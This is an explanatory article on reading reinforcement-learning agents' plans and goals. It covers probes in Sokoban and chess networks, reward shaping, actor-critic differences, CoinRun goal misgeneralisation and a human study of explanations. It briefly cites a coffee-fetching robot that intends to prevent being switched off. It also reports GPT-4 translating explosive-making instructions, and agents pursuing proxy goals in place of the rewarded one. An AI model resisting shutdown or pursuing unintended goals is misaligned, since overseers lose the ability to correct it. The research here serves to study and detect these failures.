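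Making a good agent take a worse route may also be easier than helping it, so Bush and colleagues tried 200 more corridor levels that the agent could not solve without extra time. Adding an arrow directing the agent into the corridor, or one directing the first box out of the way, let the agent solve many of them immediately. The effect depended on the layer. In the second layer, the arrow for the agent worked well, but the arrow for the box did no better than random weights.

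These levels were all handmade. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test on a similar agent, using difficult levels from a standard collection. Their probe for box movements predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They then changed the activations at single squares and recorded how often the agent's behaviour changed to match.

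| Probe | F1 score | Behaviour changed, average | Behaviour changed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The best case counts an attempt as a success if at least one of the alternative directions works without getting a box stuck. The agent probe predicts the agent's path fairly well, but changing what the probe reads rarely changes where the agent goes, so prediction alone isn't enough to show that this information guides the agent. Drawing both sets of arrows in the same colour would suggest that they are equally well supported, although the evidence for the box arrows is much stronger.

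The decoded plan also helped explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan was unusually poor when these circles began, with an F1 score of 0.51 compared with 0.68 at the same point in other games, and that it improved faster during them. When they made the agent stand still for six steps first, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent appears to walk in circles to gain time for more computation.

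### Reading the plan without a probe

A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) described a way to find plans without probes. The researchers inspected all 96 channels of the agent's memory, each of which has one activation per square, and found that many had a simple meaning. For example, a high activation in one channel means that a box on that square will move right. They classed 59 of the 96 as path channels, which hold the planned movements.

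Erasing the stored contents of the path channels at each step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't only due to the number of channels erased.

Changing the channels directly also steered the agent better than using probes. The success rate was 86.3 per cent for the box channels, compared with 82.5 per cent for the earlier box probe, and 53.2 per cent for the agent channels, compared with 20.7 per cent for the agent probe. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had given weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The agent channels scored lower than the box channels partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

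The channels also encode some of the timing that the arrows lack. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel encodes the second push until the first is over, and then a short-term channel encodes it.

The network's weights show how the plan grows. One set of weights extends a path by one square at each update, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. When there are two paths for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. To test this account, the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. The agent, trained only on 10 × 10 boards, then solved a 40 × 40 level.

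The two groups had disagreed about whether the agent searches. Based on examples, Bush and colleagues saw a strong resemblance to a search from both ends. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported with low confidence that the agent did not compare complete plans by value, because they could not find a value for each plan. The later study supports much of Bush and colleagues' view, since it identifies particular weights responsible for growth from both ends, backtracking and competition.

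But the strength of a path's activations doesn't measure its expected return. The agent loses 0.1 points per step in this version of the game, so a longer path should have a lower expected return, yet the activations don't reflect the length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because it connects the box and target first. A viewer would therefore be wrong to read a bright path as a forecast of high reward, even though the path correctly shows where the box will go.

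### A future move in chess

Stockfish's search made it hard to tell whether saliency maps could reveal a plan in a program that doesn't search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a network from another chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, with search switched off. The network takes one position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move. It has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares.

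The researchers looked for signs of the third move in a sequence, which is the player's next move after the opponent replies. They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position with a different best move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations at one square with those from the altered position.

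Replacing activations at the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, the average effect was enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any unrelated square was, on average, enough to lower it only to about 37 per cent.

They also found a single connection that often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Cutting this connection by setting one number out of about 1.5 million to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the landing square of the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

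Together, these tests are good evidence that the network uses a future move to choose the present one. But the puzzles were selected to require looking ahead, so the result doesn't show how often the network does this in ordinary play. The network learned by imitating the results of an earlier model's searches, which may have made it more likely to look ahead.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to information up to seven moves ahead and found evidence that the network considers several lines of play, although this depends heavily on the position. Finding a good line inside the network doesn't guarantee it will be played. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that preferences learned in training can override look-ahead in a chess network.

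### Moving the cheese

In an earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a representation of the destination rather than the route in an agent trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. They found that 11 of the 128 channels halfway through its network had high activations at the position of the cheese.

Copying those channels from a maze with the cheese somewhere else changed the agent's preferred action at a key junction in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when both mazes had the cheese in the same place. The researchers then raised just one of the 32,768 activations, at a place with no cheese. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese.

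Control was only partial. Some places were hard to send the agent to, and changing all 11 channels worked only slightly better than changing one. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

These channels mark where the cheese is, whether or not the agent is going there. In some mazes the agent heads for the top-right corner, where the cheese always was during training. A picture of one of these channels would still have a bright spot on the cheese, and a viewer could easily mistake that spot for the agent's destination.

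### Internal states or simulation

A simulation may be enough if the aim is only to know what an agent will do next. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared the two approaches on four Sokoban agents. MuZero and Thinker plan with a learned model of the game. The DRC has no such model but behaves as though it plans, and IMPALA, a simpler actor-critic, shows no sign of planning.

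For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. Given just the current state and action, the network predicted MuZero's actions correctly 40 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 87 per cent with the sequence of moves that MuZero had explored most often in its planning.

Adding internal activations helped only moderately for the DRC and IMPALA. Since IMPALA improved too, the gain isn't evidence of a plan, and the activations may just represent the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The DRC result also fits Bush and colleagues' finding that the agent stores its plan by square rather than as a list of upcoming actions.

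When Chung and colleagues simulated the DRC and IMPALA agents in an accurate learned model, they predicted those agents' actions even better than they predicted MuZero's and Thinker's actions from their plans. The ranking changed when they made the model too small, added random failures to the agent's moves, or displayed the agent slightly out of place. Predictions from explicit plans then generally lost less accuracy than predictions from simulation. An agent can still follow a plan it made with a faulty model, but a simulated agent reacts to the model's errors.

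The researchers also painted a random empty square blue and asked whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The square had no effect on reward. Internal activations didn't help predict this for the DRC or IMPALA, probably because the agents had no reason to represent the colour. Similarly, the activations of a robot trained only to deliver parcels quickly might contain nothing about whether it will cross a wet floor, though a simulation could show that it will.

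### When there may be nothing to find

A probe can find only what researchers test for. When Bush and colleagues probed an agent playing Mini PacMan, a simple grid version of Pacman, for where it would step next, they found little. Limiting the probe to the next 16 steps worked better, but the scores were still fairly low. The agent often seemed to plan as far as a particular pill or edible ghost, however far away it was. If so, a fixed limit of 16 steps only roughly matches the agent's plan.

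The games are also played on grids, and the networks have memories or layers with the same layout. Within that setting, the method also works on other network designs. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in a Sokoban network without memory, where the arrows for boxes improved over roughly the first ten of its 24 layers. But a robot controller that receives a list of joint angles has no grid for the arrows, and its plans may not be readable with a linear probe.

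Some recent criteria for planning still reflect this setting. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists features of planning in reinforcement-learning agents, such as predictions several steps ahead, plans that change when a route is blocked, and plans that a probe can read square by square from the memory of a ConvLSTM, the type of layer in the DRC. An agent with a different kind of network could meet the first two criteria and fail the last.

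A blank board could therefore mean that the agent has no plan, or that it has one in some other form. The Pong agent that beat its opponent with a precise series of moves might choose each move from the current screen, without representing the next one. There would then be no plan for a probe to find, although a rollout would still show where the agent sends the ball.

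## Why a forecast of reward may not show the agent's goal

A forecast of reward covers only what an agent expects to receive, and an agent can expect a reward without pursuing it. Similarly, a commuter may know that she will pass a bakery in ten minutes without going that way for the bread. If a display shows that a game-playing agent expects a reward labelled "coin" in twelve steps, most viewers will still conclude that the agent is after the coin.

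### Different rewards, same behaviour

Designers often add small rewards to guide an agent while it learns, as in Lunar Lander. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions leave the best policy unchanged. Their method gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move:

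$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A corridor has three squares and an exit at the end. The three steps forward bring rewards of 0, 0 and 10, and the discount factor is 1. On any square, the agent can instead leave by a side door for a reward of 0. If the squares have potentials of 0, 3 and 6, and the state after leaving has a potential of 0, the rewards for going forward become 0 + 3 − 0 = 3, 0 + 6 − 3 = 3 and 10 + 0 − 6 = 4.

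| Square | Forward, original | Side door, original | Forward, shaped | Side door, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 10 | 0 | 7 | −3 |
| Third | 10 | 0 | 4 | −6 |

On every square, going forward is worth 10 points more than leaving, with either set of rewards. The added terms cancel along any route, except for the potential of the starting square. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, derives that, in general, each shaped Q-value equals the original minus $\Phi(s)$. This subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

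The forecasts look different, though. Split by time, the forecast for the original reward has a single peak three steps ahead, so the agent seems to be heading for the exit. The forecast for the shaped reward is 3, 3 and 4, as if the agent were collecting something on each square. If all three squares had a potential of 10, every forward reward would be 0, and the agent would walk straight to the exit with a flat forecast.

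Comparing actions solves only part of this problem. On the second square, the total advantage of going forward is 10 in both versions. All of it comes at the second step with the original rewards, but with the shaped rewards, 6 points come immediately and 4 at the second step. Separate bars for the exit and shaping rewards wouldn't solve the problem either. On the third square, they would show +10 and −6, and a viewer might think the agent was giving something up by leaving.

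Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of added reward preserves the best policies in every environment, although multiplying all the rewards by a positive number does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result to every change that preserves the best policies. A badly chosen bonus can change what the agent does. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a destination but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. A forecast of regular rewards for approaching the destination would have been accurate even though the agent wasn't trying to get there.

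Inferring a reward function from behaviour involves the same ambiguity. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell from these demonstrations whether the distance doesn't matter or the person was too busy with the cup. In their method, the robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and asks the person about them.

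A forecast avoids this problem if the reward function is known, because nobody has to infer the reward from behaviour. But the forecast still doesn't show which of the expected rewards, if any, the agent's behaviour is aimed at.

### The critic predicts and the actor chooses

A DQN uses its Q-values to choose each move, so a forecast that adds up to them at least describes what the choice is based on. In an actor-critic agent, a forecast of reward would come from the critic, which doesn't choose the moves.

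*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) explains why the actor and the critic need different information. In its example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. To choose correctly, the actor only needs to know whether the current part is defective. The critic has to predict the total reward, which also depends on how many parts are still to come. A saliency map of the critic could therefore highlight the rest of the queue, even though it is irrelevant to the decision.

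They also trained agents on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. In some agents the actor and critic shared most of a network, and in others each had its own. Using separate networks raised the information about the agent's latest action by 23 per cent in the actor's features and lowered it by 48 per cent in the critic's. Information about which level the agent was playing fell by 20 per cent in the actor's features and rose by 35 per cent in the critic's. The actor and critic have different tasks even when they share a network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the critic's errors dominate training, the shared features may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy.

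The actor and critic are far from fully separate. Information about future reward rose by 37 per cent in the actor and 41 per cent in the critic. Garcin and colleagues also found that a separate critic biases the actor's training in ways that make the critic's own predictions easier, which affects what the agent explores. A critic's forecast is therefore reasonable evidence of what shaped the actor, but weaker evidence of what the actor is doing now.

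### The coin, the wall and the right-hand side

These measurements concern information rather than goals. An experiment in CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, gives more direct evidence that an actor and critic can favour different outcomes. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, next to a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an actor-critic agent on 100,000 such levels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the level.

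Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles and got to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in an unfamiliar situation the agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

During training, getting the coin, reaching the wall and going right all led to the same reward, so success in training did not show which of them the agent had learned to pursue. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and their agent learned to collect coins anywhere. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level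 missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so the coin had some influence on them.

Langosco and colleagues next compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. If this critic had a reward bar labelled "coin", the bar would probably rise as the agent approached the wall, even if the agent had already run past the coin.

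The actor's preference differed from the critic's. The researchers made the end wall permeable, so that the agent could walk through it. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. An actor with the same preference would have stopped there or come back, but all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

The agent's goal would therefore appear to be the coin if inferred from the reward function, or the wall if inferred from the critic's estimate, but the actor's behaviour fits neither. "Go right" fits best, although other descriptions may fit equally well. The actor and critic differed in this way even though they shared most of their network.

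Two of the other experiments show different ways a reward label can mislead. In one, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so "expects the line" would have been a poor description of what it had learned. In the other, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen.

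### Value maps in CoinRun

In an earlier study, *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a CoinRun agent that failed only about one level in 200 and examined it with saliency maps. Because the coin is the only reward, the agent's value estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level. They divided this estimate among features in one of the network's hidden layers and drew the results on the screen. Coins usually counted as "good news", while enemies and buzzsaws counted as "bad news".

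To check whether the agent used the hazard features, the researchers edited the network's weights to remove the buzzsaw feature and ran the agent on 10,000 levels. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while its losses to enemies hardly changed. This is good evidence that the feature helped the agent avoid buzzsaws. The researchers report no similar edit for coins, so the maps don't establish that the agent was heading for the coins.

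The maps also can't reliably separate the coin from the long wall, because the two appear together at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. Hilton and colleagues point out that the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The forecasts would be almost identical in ordinary levels, but only the second network's map would show the wall lowering the estimate. A network that added 2 points for the wall and none for the coin would forecast just as well.

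A forecast can even be accurate without depending on any relevant object. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly as it moved through each one. They suspect the network had memorised how many steps were left, because it relied mostly on irrelevant background objects. In two training runs, the agents completed more than 99.9 per cent of the levels they had trained on but only 62 and 64 per cent of new ones.

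### Rewards that come from a learned model

The reward functions discussed so far were rules that someone wrote down. For tasks that are hard to describe in code, researchers use human demonstrations or judgements to train a network that predicts reward. The label on a forecast may then be wrong, because the network may have learned to reward something other than the intended task.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, tested this under favourable conditions by training reward networks on the true rewards from an expert's play, which are much cleaner than human judgements. In one environment, an agent on a small grid earns 1 point for moving onto a goal block, which is in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and covers the block when it arrives. The correct rule is to compare two successive screens and check whether a block visible in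 the first is under the agent in the second.

Saliency maps showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second screen, so it couldn't have learned that rule. The researchers guessed that it predicted a reward whenever no goal block was visible, and tested this with screens they made by hand. With the block removed, the network predicted a reward close to 1, as if the agent had reached the goal. With a block in each corner, it predicted about 0 when the agent reached one of them. An agent trained on this network might forecast a reward in five steps because it predicted that the block would disappear from view, and a display would probably label that reward "goal reached".

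In the game Seaquest, the score display affected the learned reward more than any other part of the screen. The network could detect a reward from any change in those pixels, without learning anything about submarines or divers. In Breakout, the network relied on the ball instead, because the displayed score changes one step too late to be useful.

The maps were right about what the networks used, but they could still mislead people about the consequences. With two goal blocks on the grid, the learned reward was badly wrong, yet agents trained on it did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The Seaquest result was similar, though less clear-cut:

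| Seaquest version | Score after training on true reward | Score after training on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Score display visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Score display removed | 934 | 540 |

The learned reward became much noisier without the score display, but the agent trained on it still scored 540, down from 712 with the display. The reward network may not have caused the whole drop, because the agent trained on the true reward also did worse without the display.

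Michaud and colleagues connect this to the shaping result. Saliency methods treat every change in a reward as important, but doubling all rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, while swapping the rewards for the best and second-best states may change it completely. A map can therefore show a dependence that doesn't affect what agents learn to do. It can also reveal a serious fault that has not yet had any effect. For example, if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goal blocks, an agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object.

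They still think reward functions are worth examining, because a goal can be much simpler than the behaviour that serves it. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a passenger is driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict the driver's turns but can predict that they will end up at the airport. This is a good reason to look for an agent's goal, but the reward network is the right place to look only if the agent has learned to pursue what the network rewards.

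### What it would mean to intend an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the difference between the outcomes an agent intends and side effects. In the simplest version of the definition, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good as the one it chose, provided that the other action also guaranteed that outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so the damage to the car is a side effect.

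For a policy $\pi$ and an alternative $\hat\pi$, the main condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\bigl[\,U_{O=O_{\pi}}\,\bigr]$$

Here $U$ is whatever the agent tries to maximise. The right-hand side is what the agent would get from the alternative if the outcome $O$ were fixed at the value it would have had under $\pi$.

At the Ms. Pacman junction from the first section, going right for the power pill is worth 40.5 and going left for the dots is worth 27.1. If she were sure to get the pill's points at the same moment even if she went left, going left would be worth 27.1 + 40.5 = 67.6. That is more than 40.5, so she intends to get the pill. Suppose that going right also draws a harmless ghost after her. Going left would still be worth 27.1 if the ghost were sure to follow her there too, so drawing the ghost is a side effect. A reward forecast for going right gives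 only the 40.5, but the definition also requires the value of going left if the pill's points were guaranteed.

Sometimes no single outcome is enough to explain a choice. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but would keep the money if she could have only one of these. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that together would make the alternative as good as the action the agent chose. Minimal sufficient explanations for reward bars are similar, but they consist of named rewards, while Ward and colleagues' definition covers any outcome in the model.

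Under this definition, an agent can intend means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could skip either step if the result were guaranteed. An intended outcome therefore may not be the agent's final goal. An agent that needs keys to open chests can intend to collect keys without valuing them for their own sake.

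### Fixing the outcome and watching the agent

It is hard to tell from a neural network what it tries to maximise, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test. An observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. If it does, the agent intended the outcome. They prove that this test agrees with the original definition when the agent always responds to a change with the best available policy, and changes its policy only when doing so strictly increases its return.

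They apply the test to CoinRun. The ordinary agent keeps running to the end of the level when the coin is somewhere else, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places changes its route, so they conclude that this one did. The conclusion about the ordinary agent is plausible, but the experiment isn't quite the test they describe. They write that Langosco and colleagues put the coin directly in front of the agent, but its position was random. Moving a coin also doesn't guarantee that the agent gets it. A stricter test would be to award the coin automatically, let the level continue and check whether the agent still ran to the right.

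Even that result would need careful interpretation, because the agent has never played on after getting a coin and might keep running from habit. The proof assumes that the agent adapts perfectly to every change, but agents with misgeneralised goals often don't.

The observer and the agent must also share an accurate picture of cause and effect. In an example from Ward and colleagues, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the added sentence may have made it clearer what the text was about, or changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

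Finally, testing for an agent's goal depends on being able to make the right changes. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every possible combination of outcomes is impractical, so they test only whether the coin was a sufficient reason by itself. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition has a similar limit. It compares how well an agent's path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a simple rule for reacting to what is nearby. On a small grid, this correctly classed a path to the wrong place as goal-directed and aimless wandering as not goal-directed, but the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

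### Measuring preferences directly

Brown and Young (2026) made such tests systematic in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in small mazes. Twelve agents had one training stage, and the other 96 had two, usually with a different object as the goal in the second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, with 100 attempts for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

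An agent trained to find one object might have behaved erratically when faced with two. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

A difference of 1 between two objects' scores corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that the agent chooses the higher-scoring one. The researchers calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.7 per cent of the time, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences that nothing in their training had required.

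Agents that had learned to seek a certain shape or colour in the first stage often still favoured it after the second, even when the second goal didn't share it. A forecast based on the second stage's reward would leave out this older preference. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem, so it is hard to guess in advance which feature an agent will follow.

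Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. A version that used only the latest goal did worse. Leaving out the order of the two training stages made the predictions only slightly worse than the full model's. All the agents used the same kind of network and algorithm, and each had only one training run, so the results may not apply to agents that face more complicated choices.

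Other methods work from recordings or from the policy itself. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) turns recordings of an agent into a graph that describes states in terms people understand and gives the probability of each move between them. An observer proposes a goal, such as delivering soup in a cooking game, and the method estimates how strongly the agent's behaviour supports it at each point. The method doesn't need access to the reward function or the network, but it can test only the goals that someone proposes. Parts of the graph where the agent has no apparent intention can suggest other goals to test.

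People can read a policy if it is simple enough, but they can't read a network with millions of parameters this way. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The agent had learned to reach a goal on a grid with lava. The tree showed that it kept an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and avoided stepping into lava. These rules were enough to solve the one layout it had trained on, and reading the tree revealed this fault without any special test.

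### Forecasts as a tool for debugging

Reward forecasts can still be very informative when they are wrong, if a developer can compare them with the rewards that actually arrive. Hilton and colleagues searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value estimate implied. At one moment, the estimated chance of finishing the level rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin. At another, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the network had mistaken the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so a developer who watched only the game would have missed them.

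A forecast split by time could make this kind of search more precise, because it shows when each reward is expected. Suppose a developer moves the coin in CoinRun and the forecast still peaks when the agent will reach the wall, but the agent receives no reward there. The developer now knows that the critic has connected the reward with the end of the level. The developer could then make the wall permeable to see whether the actor has made the same connection.

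The comparison works only in situations where the intended goal and its substitutes lead to different rewards. In ordinary levels the coin is beside the wall, so the forecast comes true every time and doesn't reveal the fault. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training methods that favour situations where these rewards differ. A developer should check forecasts in the same situations.

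## Whether people can name an agent's goal from an explanation

When researchers test an explanation on people, they usually ask what the agent will do next. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) gave 50 people this task for Ms. Pacman. Their method fits a decision tree to an agent's choices, and participants had to work out which action the tree would select. One example in the paper takes three comparisons. Feature 13 is 6.81, more than 0.81, so the reader goes right. Feature 7 is 0.00, less than 1.97, and feature 11 is 11.71, less than 20.08, so the reader goes left twice and arrives at action 7. The features are unnamed outputs of a neural network. A careful reader could get every action right without learning whether the agent is trying to eat dots, catch ghosts or die quickly.

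A person who can predict an agent's action may still be unable to name its goal, because agents with different goals often make the same move. Suppose four agents have different goals, and at a junction two would go left and two would go right. Someone who knows that one of them will go left can rule out two goals, but still has only a 50 per cent chance of naming the right one.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that asking people to predict an agent's next action explains little over long horizons, because the agent may take thousands of actions to reach one goal. The test also rules out any explanation that mentions the next action, since that would give away the answer. Gyevnar and Towers call for a wider set of objective tests, which measure what people can do with an explanation instead of how well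 they feel they understand it. Their example is a small game in which the agent controls a soldier who defends farmers from skeletons.

| Test | Question about the soldier | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which way will it move? | Explains little over long horizons |
| Goal | Is it protecting the farmer, hunting skeletons or trying to die? | Needs a separately trained agent for each goal |
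| Sub-goal | Is it making for the bridge or the skeletons' cave? | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Changed situation | What would have to be different for it to act differently? | The smallest sufficient change is expensive to find |
| Time taken | How long do people need to answer? | Very noisy |

Sub-goals would suit long games because they cover the next few actions, but researchers might have to label them by hand. Goals are easier to check. Researchers train several agents in the same environment with different reward functions, show people an explanation of one agent's decision, and ask them to pick that agent's goal from a list.

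Gyevnar and Towers suggest other measures for people who work alongside an agent, such as the team's score or how often the partners get in each other's way. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports that spoken explanations helped people adapt to an artificial partner faster but weakened their bond with it. People can adapt faster without knowing what the partner is trying to achieve, so teamwork scores can't replace the goal test.

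### Four agents and four explanations

Towers and colleagues ran the goal test with their four Ms. Pacman agents, which they had rewarded for eating dots, for eating power pills and blue ghosts, for surviving, or for losing a life quickly. Participants saw a game screen with one of four explanations:

- a clip of what the agent did after a similar moment in recorded play;
- a graph of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, with a written summary by a language model;
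- a sentence naming the agent's next action;
- a SARFA saliency map for that action.

The 100 participants, recruited online, were from North America or the UK, spoke English as their first language and had at least a school-leaving qualification. Each answered sixteen questions, four for each type of explanation. Combining the twenty situations, four agents and four explanations gave 320 questions, and five people answered each one. Towers had picked situations that did not look too similar and in which the choice of action mattered a good deal.

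Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The table shows the number of correct answers for each goal, out of about 100, and the overall accuracy.

| Agent's goal | Clip | Reward summary | Next action | SARFA map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 41 | 31 | 25 | 27 |
| Eat power pills and ghosts | 69 | 31 | 18 | 21 |
| Survive | 58 | 27 | 46 | 27 |
| Lose a life | 45 | 51 | 26 | 16 |
| Overall | 53.0% | 34.9% | 28.7% | 22.5% |

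With 400 independent answers per explanation, guessing would usually produce an accuracy between 21 and 29 per cent. Accuracy with the next action and with the SARFA maps fell in that range. Accuracy with the clips was far higher, at 53 per cent, but if people either know the answer or guess, that corresponds to knowing it only about 37 per cent of the time.

Individual scores followed a similar pattern. If everybody guessed, about five people in 100 would get at least three of their four questions right. Five did with SARFA maps, eight with the next action, nine with the reward summaries and 44 with the clips.

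### Where people went wrong

People who watched clips mostly confused goals that lead to similar behaviour. For the agent that ate dots, 46 answers named power pills and ghosts and 41 named dots. For the agent trying to lose a life, 28 answers named power pills and ghosts and 21 named survival. These mistakes are understandable because an agent that runs at a ghost looks the same for a few seconds whether it is about to eat the ghost or be eaten. When the ghosts are blue and harmless, the agent trying to lose a life has to keep away from them until they change back, which looks like caution.

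Almost all of the reward summaries' advantage over guessing came from one goal. Accuracy was 50.5 per cent for the agent trying to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards, and averaged about 30 per cent for the other three. Participants could have done better, and been right half the time overall, by choosing "lose a life" whenever the rewards were negative and guessing among the other three goals whenever they were positive. They rarely chose "lose a life" when the rewards were positive, but when the rewards were negative, about half their answers named a goal that could bring only positive rewards.

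To tell the positive goals apart, participants had to notice how often the rewards came. The agent that survived expected a steady half point per step, yet 42 answers mistook it for the one eating dots, while 27 identified it correctly. Towers suspects that many participants lacked the technical knowledge to connect a pattern of rewards with a goal. One wrote that they would not feel confident "without being more involved in that sort of mathematics".

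For the next action, the 46 correct answers on survival partly reflect a habit of choosing survival. Participants chose it in 144 of their 400 answers, including a third of the cases where it was wrong. They chose power pills and ghosts only 59 times. Towers found that agents with different goals shared a best action in nine of the twenty situations, which may partly explain this preference. He also suspects that people prefer to see an agent as doing something sensible.

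With SARFA maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People mistook the agent eating dots for the one eating power pills and ghosts, and they mistook the agent eating power pills and ghosts and the agent trying to survive for each other. Some of these margins are small enough to be chance, such as 30 answers against 27 for the dot-eating agent. The clearest error was with the agent trying to lose a life. In about 100 answers, people chose eating dots 37 times and the correct goal only 16 times.

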